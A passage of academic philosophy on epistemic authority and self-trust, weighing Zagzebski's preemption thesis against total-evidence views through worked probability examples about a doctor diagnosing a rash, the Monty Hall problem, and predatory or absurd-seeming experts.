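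Zagzebski has a reply in her third step. She says that I have more reason to trust my faculties when I am careful than when I am tired, hurried or hoping for a particular answer. If I think that, I must regard care as a sign of truth, and other people can be careful too. I have no choice but to rely on my own faculties, but I also have this reason to trust them, and it would be inconsistent to deny that it applies to other people who are equally careful.

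However, I need evidence about the planks. The reply shows that I should trust people I have found to be careful and well placed, and an egoist could agree with most of that. It doesn't show that I owe any trust to someone I know nothing about, unless I already have some idea of how careful people generally are. A universalist may say that everyone has some idea from living among people, but that is the kind of evidence Fricker asks for. So the argument is stronger against someone who thinks her own opinions are special than against someone who only wants grounds for relying on a stranger.

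Finnur Dellsén also questions the charge of incoherence. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, he says that it leaves "a huge explanatory gap". If it is incoherent to work things out for oneself when someone equally reliable has already done so, he asks, why have people evolved to do it, and why do they admire it in others? Zagzebski cannot easily give the obvious reply, that people have evolved to do many things that aren't rational, because she defines rationality as doing better what we do naturally.

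Dellsén's own explanation is that thinking for oneself can benefit other people. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, he grants for the sake of argument that Zagzebski is right about belief. But a patient who asks for a second opinion wants to know what the second doctor makes of the symptoms and test results alone, not what she believes after taking the first doctor's diagnosis into account. Dellsén borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it, which is having a policy of treating it as given in a certain context. The second doctor can accept her own diagnosis when she advises the patient and still have doubts about it because a good colleague disagrees.

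This is useful to the patient, because a second opinion tells him more if it is independent of the first. The second doctor keeps her opinion separate only so that other people can use it, and gives it no extra weight in her own beliefs. Dellsén's argument therefore doesn't vindicate the egoist, who gives her own opinion extra weight because it is hers.

### What is wrong with the father

Alex and colleagues think the father's case shows a general fault in Zagzebski's theory, which is that it isn't tied closely enough to truth. You can make any belief agree with your others if you are willing to change enough of them. The father knows he will still hold his belief after any future reflection, so he can predict that it will pass Zagzebski's test. Alex and colleagues don't blame him for believing that his son is alive, but they deny that he is justified.

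Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, answered that the father isn't conscientious. His own faculties give him overwhelming evidence that his son is dead, and will go on doing so because the son will never come home. To keep believing his son is alive, he must continually invent reasons why sources he has always trusted have become unreliable and why each new source is mistaken. He is trying to hold on to the belief rather than to have a true one. If he really can't do otherwise, she sees nothing more to say than that he can't be rational.

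She also denied that his good reasons could support one conclusion while his conscientious judgment supported another. On her view, a reason just is something that a conscientious person would take as a sign of the truth. We aim for beliefs that fit the world, though harmony is our only test of whether they do.

Alex, Joly Chock and colleagues (2018), in *Conscientiousness and Other Problems*, challenge Zagzebski by asking whether being conscientious means doing your own best or meeting a standard that doesn't depend on you. If it means doing your own best, we can suppose that the father is doing his, and he counts as conscientious. If it means meeting an outside standard, he fails, but Zagzebski hasn't said what the standard is. Alex and colleagues add that she seems to mean the first when she discusses disagreement, where she advises people to side with whatever they trust most on careful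 reflection.

Part of the outside standard is not mysterious. Suppose that before the letter came the father put the chance that his son had died at 5%. Suppose also that the army sends such letters about practically every soldier who dies, and by mistake about one living soldier in a thousand. The letter should raise his credence to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001),

or about 98%, before he has spoken to any of his son's friends. This depends on how often army letters are right, and his trust in them doesn't change that.

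Zagzebski could add that the father knows he would feel sure his son was alive whether or not it was true, so his feeling is no sign that his son is alive. A man who cared about the truth and noticed this would stop counting the feeling as evidence. Only a father who failed to notice it could pass the test by doing his best, and Alex and colleagues can fairly insist that he would still be wrong.

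Prejudice is a more common case of a belief that survives reflection because the believer can't see what sustains it. Alex and colleagues imagine a community that distrusts a female scientist. Its members reflect carefully, find that their distrust fits everything else they think, and reject the evidence in her favour. Zagzebski replied that this is why we need to trust people outside our own circle, who can see our biases when we can't. Her critics answered that a community can regard outsiders as rational and still trust its own beliefs more, and that Zagzebski's advice on disagreement would then let it keep those beliefs. The critics seem to be right, because outsiders can correct a bias only if the people who have it give outsiders' word more weight than the bias inclines them to, and trust that starts from oneself doesn't ensure that.

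Baril doubts that harmony is the right aim. She mentions Stella, in *A Streetcar Named Desire*, who refuses to believe Blanche's claim to have been raped by Stella's husband. Believing Blanche would be more rational, though it would wreck Stella's peace of mind. Fricker makes a related criticism in *Doing (Better) What Comes Naturally* (2015), disputing Zagzebski's view that people regulate themselves rationally by removing conflict from their minds.

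The father has another option if Cohen is right that accepting something differs from believing it. He can't make himself feel that his son is dead, but he can treat it as given when he decides what to do. He can arrange the funeral, write to the bank and answer the letters of condolence while part of him still expects his son to come home. His mind would be in conflict for the rest of his life, but he would be more rational than the father who had found peace.

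## Doctor and patient: should an expert's verdict replace one's own reasons?

A man thinks the rash on his forearm is an allergic reaction because it came up the day after he changed his washing powder. His doctor examines it and tells him it is not an allergy. Most philosophers would say that he should now believe the doctor, but they disagree about what should happen to his own reason. On the preemption view, her verdict replaces his reasons, so he should no longer base any belief about the rash on the change of washing powder. On the total evidence view, he should keep the change as a weak reason and add her verdict as a strong one.

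Zagzebski, who argued that trusting oneself commits one to trusting others, holds the preemption view, which she adapted from a theory of law and government.

### Raz's account of orders

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how obedience could be rational, since obeying seems to mean doing something because someone said so, whether or not it is worth doing. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a legitimate authority performs a service by helping people act on the reasons they already have. They often do this better by following the authority than by working out for themselves what to do.

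Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator. She should decide it by looking at the deeds and who paid for the fence, which are the reasons the neighbours already had. After she rules, they have to stop arguing from the deeds. If they weighed her ruling against the deeds, they would have gained nothing by going to her.

Raz's account includes four claims:

- *Dependence*: an authority should base her directives on reasons that already apply to the people she directs.
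- *Normal justification*: the usual way to show that she has authority over someone is to show that he will probably comply better with those reasons by treating her directives as binding than by trying to follow the reasons directly.
- *Preemption*: her directive is a reason to do as she says, and it takes the place of some of his other reasons.
- *Content-independence*: the directive gives him a reason because she issued it, and not because of what it requires. If she had ruled the other way, that ruling would have bound him too.

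Raz thought much of this also applies to belief. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes a later paper in which Raz says that an expert's advice does you no good unless you let it replace your own weighing of the evidence.

### Zagzebski's version for belief

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski adapts Raz's account of authority by replacing directives with beliefs. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief in a claim *p* gives me a reason to believe *p* that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than merely joining them. Her content-independence thesis is that I have this reason because the authority holds the belief, whatever the belief is. If the doctor had said the rash was an allergy, the man would have had the same kind of reason to believe that.

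She gives two versions of the justification thesis. In the first, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by adopting it than by working the question out myself. In the second, I must judge that a belief I take from that person is more likely to survive my own later reflection than one I work out myself.

Under preemption, the man can still remember the washing powder, mention it to the doctor and think that it would be some evidence of an allergy if he had nothing else to go on. He just stops using it to support a belief.

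McMyler accepts that people can have authority over belief but doubts that Zagzebski has described it correctly. An order is an act meant to change what others have reason to do, and nobody holds a belief for that purpose. If you copy your neighbour's way of pruning roses, or follow a crowd that seems to know the way to a lecture, you may be wise to rely on them, but they haven't exercised authority over you. McMyler thinks telling someone something is a closer parallel to giving an order. This distinction makes little difference to the man with the rash, because his doctor did tell him.

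His other doubt is more serious. Raz describes preemptive reasons as second-order reasons, which are reasons for or against acting on other reasons. A sergeant's order to march, for example, is a reason not to act on your tiredness. McMyler can't see how a reason for belief could work like this. If someone bribed the man to ignore the washing powder, he would have a reason to ignore it, but the bribe wouldn't be evidence about his rash. So a defender of preemption needs a reason for setting evidence aside that has something to do with the truth.

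### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument for replacing your own reasons with an expert's verdict comes from an example of Raz's. You have to decide whether to sell some shares, and all you know about a financial expert is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. If you let her judgment replace yours, you will be wrong only as often as she is. If you weigh her judgment against yours and sometimes follow your own, you will do as well as she does when you follow her and worse when you don't. Zagzebski thinks the argument applies equally to deciding what to do and what to believe.

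To test the argument with numbers, suppose the doctor is right about rashes like this one 90% of the time and the patient 60% of the time. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and the two answers were equally likely before anyone looked. They judge independently, the patient from what he remembers and the doctor from what she sees on his skin. On average, 1,000 such cases would turn out as follows.

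| | Cases | Doctor right | Patient right | Chance that the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 580 | 540 | 540 | 93.1% |
| They disagree | 420 | 360 | 60 | 85.7% |

If the patient followed his own judgment in one disagreement out of three, chosen at random, he would be right in 800 cases and the doctor in 900, which is the loss Raz described.

But a patient who weighed the evidence correctly would never do this. Even when he disagrees with the doctor, she is 85.7% likely to be right, so he would accept her answer every time and be right in 900 cases, the same as if he had preempted. Raz's argument shows that it is a mistake to give your own judgment too much weight, but the total evidence view doesn't require that.

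The two policies do differ in how confident the patient should be. If he preempts, his credence in the doctor's verdict is always 90%. If he weighs everything, it is 93.1% when he and the doctor agree and 85.7% when they disagree. One way to score a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A patient who preempts scores 0.01 in the 90% of cases where the doctor is right and 0.81 in the 10% where she is wrong, for an average of 0.0900. A patient who weighs everything averages 0.0887.

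This improvement of about 1.5% is tiny but could still affect what he does. Suppose the cream she prescribes has side effects, so that it is worth using only if she is at least 88% likely to be right. A patient who preempts will use it every time. One who weighs everything will use it when he and the doctor agree and ask for a skin test when they don't. To do this, though, he needs a fair idea of how reliable he is and needs to know that his evidence is independent of hers.

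### Keren on the difference between belief and action

Arnon Keren also defends preemption, but he thinks Raz's argument fails when the question is what to believe. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, he points out that someone who puts off deciding whether to sell his shares still has them, so in practice he has only two options. A person wondering what to believe has a third option, suspending judgment, and its results differ from those of believing either answer.

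In the example, a patient who always believes the doctor ends up with 900 true beliefs and 100 false ones. If he suspends judgment whenever they disagree, he ends up with 540 true beliefs and only 40 false ones, which is fewer errors than the doctor makes. Which policy is better depends on how bad he thinks errors are. In the scoring used earlier for James, where a true belief gains one point and a false one loses *c*, always believing the doctor scores 900 − 100*c* and suspending judgment scores 540 − 40*c*, so suspending judgment is better if *c* is greater than 6. A patient who wants above all to avoid false beliefs therefore has a good use for his own opinion, even though it is much less reliable than hers.

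Keren also thinks Zagzebski's justification thesis sets too low a standard. In one example, Al knows he is hopeless at some subject and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less hopeless. He is more likely to be right if he believes her than if he tries to work out the answer himself, but if someone asked how he knew, "my other methods are even worse" wouldn't be an adequate reply. Doing the best we can makes sense when we must act, but nobody has to believe anything about Al's question. Zagzebski admits that her thesis needs some qualification for this reason, though Keren says she doesn't explain what else the believer needs.

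Keren thinks the answer lies in another difference between orders and testimony. A government that tells everyone to drive on the left gives them a reason to do so that nobody had before. The doctor can't create a reason in this way to think the rash is not an allergy. If she had no good reason to think so herself, her word would only mislead. On his account, an epistemic authority passes on reasons she already has, and the patient is justified in believing her only if he is justified in thinking she has them.

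This is hard to reconcile with Lackey's example of a creationist teacher, whose pupils seem to learn about human evolution from someone who doesn't believe in it. Keren replies that in such cases the hearer's belief must have some support besides the speaker's word.

Keren rejects the track-record argument for preemption and argues instead from the criticisms we make of one another. If Trevor says "Trust me" and we believe him, he can't complain that we failed to consider all the evidence. But if Esther shows us good evidence and we believe her conclusion, she can fairly tell us we should have looked further. Similarly, we don't trust a babysitter if we hide cameras around the house just in case. On this view, trusting someone includes having a reason not to take precautions, and weighing the evidence for ourselves is a precaution.

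Keren distinguishes trust from authority by how strong this reason is. The doctor trusts the patient when he says that the rash itches at night, though he isn't an authority for her. She may check, but she doesn't have to. He, however, would be irresponsible to ignore her verdict and rely on his own judgment. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks whether we could still have duties like this towards people who know more than we do if we gave up preemption, and looks for an account of them that keeps to the ordinary norms of evidence.

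The philosopher Katherine Dormandy replies that Keren is wrong about what we criticise. We criticise a stubborn patient because he still thinks his rash is an allergy after a doctor has told him it isn't. We hardly ever ask what other reasons he has kept. In the numerical example, a patient who weighed everything would also believe the doctor, so we would have nothing to criticise.

### What if the doctor has already heard about the washing powder?

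Most doctors ask questions before they give a verdict. Suppose this one asked the man what he had changed recently, took his answer into account and then said she was 90% sure that the rash was not an allergy. He gains nothing by adjusting her figure for the washing powder, because she has already considered it. His credence that the rash is not an allergy should be 90%, whether or not his own evidence suggests an allergy.

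If he counts it again, he will move to 93.1% or 85.7% as before, but now both figures are wrong. If his own guess is still right 60% of the time, his average score worsens from 0.0900 to about 0.0913. Keren makes a similar objection to adding an authority's judgment to reasons that you and the authority share.

This version of the case supports the preemption view, since it is closer to a real consultation and the patient does best by letting the doctor's verdict replace his reasons. But it doesn't refute the total evidence view, on which he should count all his evidence, and each piece only once. A patient who does this carefully will also stay at 90%. The advantage of preemption is that he doesn't have to work out how much of his evidence the doctor has used.

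### What if the patient overrates himself?

Suppose instead that the doctor has not used the man's evidence, and that he thinks he is right about rashes 95% of the time, although the true figure is still 60%. When they disagree, he puts the probability that he is right at

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9),

or about 68%. He therefore overrules her in every disagreement, and his accuracy falls to 60%, as if he had never gone to see her. His average score rises to about 0.21, more than twice what it would have been if he had simply believed her.

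This seems a strong argument for preemption. The total evidence view doesn't justify his mistake, but it leaves the weighing to him, and he is bad at it. Following a rule to let the doctor's verdict replace his own reasons would have prevented the damage.

However, Zagzebski's rule wouldn't have applied to him. On her justification thesis, the doctor's belief has authority for him only if he conscientiously judges that he would do better by sharing it. A man who thinks he is right 95% of the time won't judge that he would do better by sharing the beliefs of someone who is right 90% of the time. If he has thought about it as carefully as he can, the doctor is not his authority, and he may keep relying on his own reasons.

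Preemption would help a slightly different man, who admits that doctors are better than he is at diagnosing rashes but sometimes feels sure that his doctor is wrong about a particular rash. If feeling sure doesn't make him more likely to be right, and he trusts the feeling over the doctor in one disagreement out of three, his accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A man who knew this about himself would have a good reason to adopt a rule of ignoring such feelings.

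He would lose something by following the rule if his confidence did track the truth, for example if he remembered a tick bite he hadn't thought to mention. Then his evidence might be better than her verdict. He should tell her, and she will probably look at the rash again.

### Reasons on the doctor's side

Now suppose instead that the patient's own reason supports the doctor's verdict. He had already decided that it wasn't an allergy, because he had used the same powder for years without trouble. On Zagzebski's view, he must stop basing his belief on that reason when he learns that the doctor agrees.

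Jäger thinks that preemption gives especially bad results in cases like this, where the layperson and the authority already share a belief. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) extends the objection to degrees of belief that lean the same way. A patient whose independent evidence makes him 60% sure should become 93.1% sure when he hears that the doctor is 90% sure. Preemption leaves him at 90%, so his own evidence adds nothing.

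Jäger's other objection concerns understanding. He calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that subjects should submit to a sovereign's judgment. Jäger recommends a "Socratic" approach, in which a good authority tells you what she believes and also helps you see how good your own reasons are. The doctor might explain that a reaction to washing powder would normally appear wherever the patient's clothes touch him, whereas his rash stops where the cuff of a gardening glove would be. He would then share her belief and also see where he had gone wrong. If he had set his reasons aside, he would have had no occasion to correct them.

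A preemptionist can reply that the patient may think about his reasons as much as he likes, as long as he doesn't base his belief on them. That answers the worry about understanding fairly well, but it doesn't explain why he shouldn't use a good reason that supports the verdict.

Dormandy develops this objection by distinguishing between having a good reason for a belief and basing the belief on it. Suppose a botanist on a mountain walk tells you that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians, and you had already concluded the same from a field guide. Dormandy thinks you are better justified if you base your belief on both. You may be entitled to more confidence, and your belief will be more stable, because you still have the field guide if the botanist turns out to have faked her qualifications.

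This second advantage survives even if the authority has already used your evidence. The patient whose doctor asked about the washing powder, and who agreed with her verdict, should have a credence of 90%, however he bases it. If he then learns that she is an impostor who answers at random, his own evidence still leaves him 60% sure that the rash is not an allergy, whereas someone with no evidence of his own would drop to 50%. A preemptionist may say that the patient can go back to the reasons he set aside. Dormandy answers that he may have forgotten them by then, and that in the meantime his belief rested entirely on an impostor's word.

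She herself proposes that you base your belief on the authority's word together with any other reasons for it. You keep the reasons against it in mind, but they lose all their force because you can assume that the authority has taken them into account. If they still have some force, she says, the other person isn't a full authority for you, but something more like a doctoral student's supervisor, whose opinion should influence your belief without settling it.

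### Can preemption be weakened?

Dormandy's proposal resembles a weaker form of preemption, in which an authority's word excludes only the reasons against what she says. Raz understood practical authority this way, since someone who obeys a law against killing may also refrain from killing because it is wrong. The weaker view avoids Jäger's objection about shared beliefs. It also seems to keep the advantage of the track-record argument, because only contrary reasons could lead a patient to overrule his doctor.

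Rico Hauswald criticises weakened versions of preemption in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism*. The example shows one difficulty. If the patient counts his own judgment when it agrees with the doctor's but not when it disagrees, his credence will be 93.1% in 580 cases and 90% in the other 420. On average he will be 91.8% sure of verdicts that are right 90% of the time. He can also predict that consulting his own reasons will either make him more confident in the doctor or make no difference. Evidence can't work like that, because if agreement is a reason to be more confident, disagreement has to be a reason to be less confident.

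Dormandy can answer that the doctor has already allowed for the reasons against her verdict. But then the doctor has presumably allowed for the reasons in its favour too, so those shouldn't raise the patient's confidence either, though they would still be useful if she turned out to be a fraud. The patient should therefore treat both kinds of reason alike, counting only those the doctor hasn't already taken into account.

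### The expert as an adviser

In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey rejects altogether the idea that an expert's testimony preempts, or defeats, a layperson's other relevant reasons. She objects partly because of what this idea implies about experts who abuse their position. She thinks of the expert as an adviser rather than an authority. An adviser's word can be very strong evidence, but the layperson still weighs it with his other reasons.

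She also argues that the authority model provides no way to deal with widespread disagreement among experts. Suppose the patient sees a second, independent doctor who is as reliable as the first. If both say that the rash is not an allergy, the probability that they are right is 81/82, or nearly 99%, and his own view hardly matters. In 18% of cases, they will contradict each other and their verdicts will cancel out. A patient who weighs his own judgment along with theirs can then rely on it and be right 60% of the time. It is unclear what a patient who preempts should do, since both verdicts have replaced his own reasons and he has no basis for choosing between them.

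A preemptionist could say that if the doctors disagree, neither verdict replaces the patient's own reasons. That is sensible, but it makes preemption depend on the evidence as a whole, which is what should decide the matter on the total evidence view.

Sofia Bokros has tried to resolve the dispute by asking which response will make a layperson's beliefs most accurate. On a deference model like hers, an authority is someone whose degree of belief you should adopt when you learn it. If you know only that the doctor is 90% sure, you should be 90% sure too. You should do this because you expect the doctor's degree of belief to be more accurate than any you could reach yourself, so you don't need a special kind of reason that excludes other reasons.

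This approach explains why each side is right about some cases. If the doctor has already used the patient's evidence, adopting her credence gives him the best score he can get. If she hasn't, combining her judgment with his would improve his score slightly, by 0.0013. He may still reasonably defer, because a patient who tries to do better has to estimate his own reliability, and the man who put his at 95% did far worse. But accuracy justifies deference only while deferring is the best available policy, and some preemptionists think an authority's verdict binds us more strongly than that.

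### Preemption as defeat

In a 2020 paper, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann try to derive preemption from principles that most philosophers already accept, by treating it as a special case of defeat. They call this kind of defeat source-sensitive because the defeater concerns how a particular person uses his evidence, and may leave the evidence itself unaffected.

On their view, a layperson who hears from an authority is much like the sleepless detective in the opening section, who had reason to doubt his conclusion although the fingerprints were as good as ever. The washing powder may be real evidence, and the doctor can use it properly. But the patient has learned that someone far better at judging such evidence has already judged the question, so he has reason not to rely on his own judgment. Her verdict undercuts his use of the evidence, which leaves her verdict as the basis for his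 belief.

This account answers McMyler's doubt about second-order reasons. The patient disregards the washing powder as evidence because he has learned that his way of using it is a poor guide to the truth, and he would not have learned this from a bribe. The account also handles the man who thinks he is right 95% of the time better than Zagzebski's does. If he has ample evidence that doctors are better than he is at diagnosing rashes, he has misjudged his own reliability, and he has a defeater whether or not he heeds that evidence.

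Hexsel defends Constantin and Grundmann's argument against some of Lackey's objections, but only after narrowing the thesis. He claims that accepting the narrower version need not leave someone at the mercy of predatory authorities.

### Grundmann's theory

Grundmann (2026) develops this idea most fully in the book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*. He argues that laypeople who learn what experts think may no longer be able to use their own critical reasoning to form beliefs on the subject. He traces this view through Raz, Keren, Zagzebski and Gadamer, and holds that none of them fully explained why an expert's word should have this effect. His explanation is that expert testimony gives laypeople higher-order defeaters. He also answers the ten most common objections to preemption and applies the theory to expert advice in politics, conspiracy theories and the Enlightenment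 ideal of thinking for oneself.

The theory still lets laypeople do some thinking of their own. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, limits preemption to domain-specific reasons, those that bear on the subject the expert is talking about. The patient may not use his ideas about washing powder against the doctor's verdict. But without knowing anything about skin, he can still ask whether she is qualified, whether she looked at his arm and whether she makes money from the cream.

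They also help him tell an authority from someone who is merely an expert. According to *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025), an expert lacks authority on a given question if her belief about it is not well founded. A dermatologist who glances at the rash from across the room is still an expert, but she can only offer a guess.

The claim that the doctor's verdict defeats the patient's reasons is strange when she agrees with him. Before he went to her, he already knew that he was right about rashes only 60% of the time, so he learns from her verdict how likely he is to be right about this one, not that he is bad at judging them. If she disagrees with him, that probability falls from 60% to 14.3%, and it makes sense to say that he has lost his right to rely on his own judgment. If she agrees, it rises to 93.1%.

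Grundmann could reply that the doctor's agreement shows only that the patient's conclusion is probably true, not that he reasoned well. A man who decided from his horoscope that his rash was harmless is also probably right if the doctor agrees, and we wouldn't want him to keep relying on horoscopes. That is true, but the patient's reasoning, unlike the horoscope, is better than chance on the figures in the example, and his agreement with the doctor makes her verdict more probable. His reasons add nothing to hers only if she has already used them or if he is no better than chance at judging rashes.

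Many laypeople are probably no more accurate than chance on technical questions, and some may be worse. For them, the argument from defeat seems to succeed completely. For a patient who knows a little and has evidence of his own, it seems to show that his reasons should count for much less than he is inclined to think. According to the book's summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, expert testimony "partly preempts" laypeople's critical reasoning. That is easier to defend than the claim that testimony always replaces such reasoning entirely.

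In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann also blames two Enlightenment principles for some of the present distrust of experts. One is that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction, and the other is that they should treat every rational person's judgment as relevant. He thinks both principles conflict with rationality and help conspiracy theories spread. The conflict with rationality follows if his theory of defeat is right. The claim about conspiracy theories concerns what happens when people think for themselves, so it needs evidence from psychology.

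In a 2025 paper, Grundmann discussed how a layperson can defer to experts and still think for himself. He argued that it is not enough to point out that the layperson always decides whether and how to defer. A patient who chose his doctor carefully and then never thought about his rash again would be thinking for himself about which doctor to trust, but not about the rash.

He could do more than that and still accept preemption. He could read about allergies, keep a record of when the rash itches and try to work out what the doctor had seen that he had missed. If he concluded that she was wrong, he could tell her why. Until she answered, he would treat his conclusion as a question for her and go on believing what she had told him.

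## An abusive expert and a verdict that seems absurd: when may a layperson refuse?

The doctor who examined the rash was honest and usually right, and she said nothing hard to believe. Jennifer Lackey's main objections to preemption concern other kinds of authority, such as a respected man who says something monstrous or a doctor who uses his patients' trust to abuse them.

### A pastor's verdict on women

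In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) imagines that she regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and that he tells her women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence that this is false. But if his word replaces her own reasons on the subject, she may no longer use that evidence, and the rational thing is to believe him.

Zagzebski had already considered a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She said you would trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than your judgment that he is a good guide to your health, so he would lose his authority over you. Lackey doubts that this happens reliably. Someone who grew up among white supremacists judges her teachers by beliefs they gave her, so their claims about race won't strike her as odd. Lackey adds that a follower who does find a claim absurd must have compared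 it with the rest of what she knows, which "just sounds like weighing".

She finds the same difficulty in an experiment that Zagzebski cites in support of preemption. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about three times in four, so they are right in only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

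of cases. Zagzebski concludes that once we have found an expert, we should follow her advice all of the time. Lackey replies that someone who follows an authority except when he says something outrageous is behaving like the people in the experiment, not like the rats. She thinks we can do better than the rats anyway, by following an authority unless we are certain that he is wrong, or know that he is, or find what he says highly doubtful.

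In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Augusto Hexsel argues that a layperson can seldom know that an expert is wrong, since the expert's opinion is itself a reason for the layperson to doubt their own. He also denies that being certain makes a layperson more likely to be right. People are often certain because they know too little about a subject to see what could be wrong with their view.

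### The Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem illustrates Hexsel's point about certainty. A car is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors, say door 3, and the car isn't there. He then lets you switch to door 2. Grundmann reports that in several studies an average of 85% of people stayed with their first choice. Two doors are left, and it seems obvious that each has an even chance.

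Mathematicians say that you should switch. Suppose you play 300 times, always choosing door 1, and the car is behind each door 100 times.

| Car is behind | Games | Host opens | Wins if you stay | Wins if you switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 100 | Door 2 or 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Door 2 | 100 | Door 3 | 0 | 100 |
| Door 3 | 100 | Door 2 | 0 | 100 |

Switching wins 200 games in 300 because the host avoids the car. If he opened door 2 or door 3 at random, he would reveal the car in 100 of the 300 games, and you would win half of the remaining 200 whether you stayed or switched. So people who think the chances are even would be right if the host chose at random.

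Grundmann gives other examples of truths that sound false. If you lengthened a rope that fitted tightly round the equator by 12 metres, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground, though most people would expect it to lie almost on the ground. Adding 12 metres to a circle's circumference adds 12/2π metres to its radius, whatever the size of the circle. The towers of the World Trade Center fell in 14 to 16 seconds, while an object dropped from the top would have taken about nine. The experts' simulations gave about the time observed, though some people think a fall that fast is impossible without explosives.

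He calls a judgment outrageous for someone if she has a strong impression that it is false, and he concludes that this impression is no reason to reject what an expert says. The examples don't quite establish that, because they show only that an absurd-sounding verdict can be true, and Lackey can agree. On her view, a contestant should weigh a hunch about the two doors against the agreement of mathematicians, which easily outweighs it. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) she had concluded that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

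How strongly a statement's seeming absurd counts against it depends on how often true and false statements seem absurd to you. Suppose an authority makes 1,000 statements, of which 990 are true. If 2% of the true ones and half of the false ones sound absurd to you, that is about 20 truths and five falsehoods. An absurd-sounding statement is then 20% likely to be false, compared with 1% for all her statements. You should still believe it, but you have a good reason to ask someone else. If the subject is modern physics, and 20% of the truths sound absurd to you, the likelihood falls to about 2.5%, and the impression hardly matters.

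Grundmann would object that the impression of absurdity no longer carries any weight once the expert has given a verdict, just as the wall's red look is no longer evidence of its colour once you learn about the red lamp. But the wall looks red under the lamp whatever its colour, whereas falsehoods may still strike you as absurd more often than truths do. Grundmann thinks this feeling is a poor guide when experts speak, because their findings often conflict with what laypeople already believe and are hard to follow. He also cites David Dunning's research suggesting that incompetent people don't notice their own incompetence. These are good reasons to distrust the feeling about relativity but weaker reasons to distrust it about the pastor, and Grundmann himself allows that someone with only weak evidence that a speaker is an expert may sometimes reject a verdict because it is outrageous.

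### What a layperson may still use

Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply about the pills fails, because a reason that has no weight can't justify rejecting an authority. But he limits preemption to reasons about the expert's own subject, so he thinks laypeople can often refuse on other grounds.

Some of these grounds for refusal concern the speaker, such as independent signs that the expert is lying, joking, taking bribes or repeating somebody else's mistake. You also can't accept on an expert's authority that there are no experts, because accepting it would remove your reason for believing her.

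Some reasons for rejecting an expert's claim come from outside her subject. If a biologist's theory contains an obvious contradiction, a reader who knows some logic can reject it without knowing any biology. A forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes makes a claim about mechanics as well as weather, and anyone can see that a wind is very unlikely to pull potatoes out of the ground and pick up nothing else.

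A layperson also has a reason not to believe an expert if most other experts in the field disagree with her. Even laypeople's opinions can count against her. Grundmann says that an expert at mental arithmetic who is right 90% of the time is outweighed by 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time and all independently reach another answer. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and each layperson is right 51% of the time, 55 of them are enough, because the odds in the expert's favour are nine to one and (0.51/0.49) to the 55th power is just over 9. This assumes that they answer independently, but in practice 55 people who agree have usually influenced one another.

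Finally, laypeople know some things better than experts do, or at least as well. If you are in pain and a doctor tells you after a brain scan that you are not, you may ignore her. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than you can, but she is no better at seeing whether it is in the sky tonight.

Grundmann tests this approach on eight outrageous judgments, including the pills, the potatoes and a calculator that displays "2 + 2 = 5". He finds that laypeople can reject six of them without using their own reasons about the subject. The other two are variants of the pills and the pastor, set in a community with no access to outside experts. Ordinarily you could reject the prescription because you would have heard if anyone took 4,000 pills an hour, and the pastor's claim because other moral thinkers deny it. In an isolated community you would have neither reason. Grundmann accepts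 that it would then be rational to believe both men, and says that rational beliefs are sometimes false.

He probably concedes too much about the pills. At 4,000 an hour, you would have to swallow more than one a second and could never sleep, so you need no medical knowledge to see that the prescription is impossible to follow. A smaller but still deadly dose would be a better test. An isolated patient might well trust it, as many patients once trusted bloodletting, and it is hard to call those patients irrational.

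Grundmann's concession about the pastor is harder to accept. A woman can see for herself whether the women in her village are honest and kind, as she can see a comet, and the pastor has no better view. It is also unclear why she should regard him as an expert. A layperson can check an astronomer's predictions, but Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that we have no independent check on who is good at answering moral questions. If the only people who vouch for the pastor are those he has taught, her evidence that he is an authority is weak, so his word has less force on Grundmann's theory.

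However, the woman has used many reasons of her own to reach this verdict. A preemptionist can say that these reasons concern the people she lives with and the pastor's credentials, not moral theory. Allowing only reasons from outside the expert's subject is a real restriction, because it would stop a contestant from arguing that two doors must mean even chances. But the pastor will say that his subject includes what women are like, and preemptionism protects her only if he is wrong about that.

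### A doctor who lies

Larry Nassar was a team doctor for USA Gymnastics for almost two decades. In 2018 he was sentenced to up to 175 years in prison. He had sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women through examinations that had no medical purpose. *False Authorities* (Jäger 2024) quotes several of their statements to the court. One woman said that he had also deceived her mother, who was present at all her appointments. Coaches and colleagues who thought highly of him kept sending him patients.

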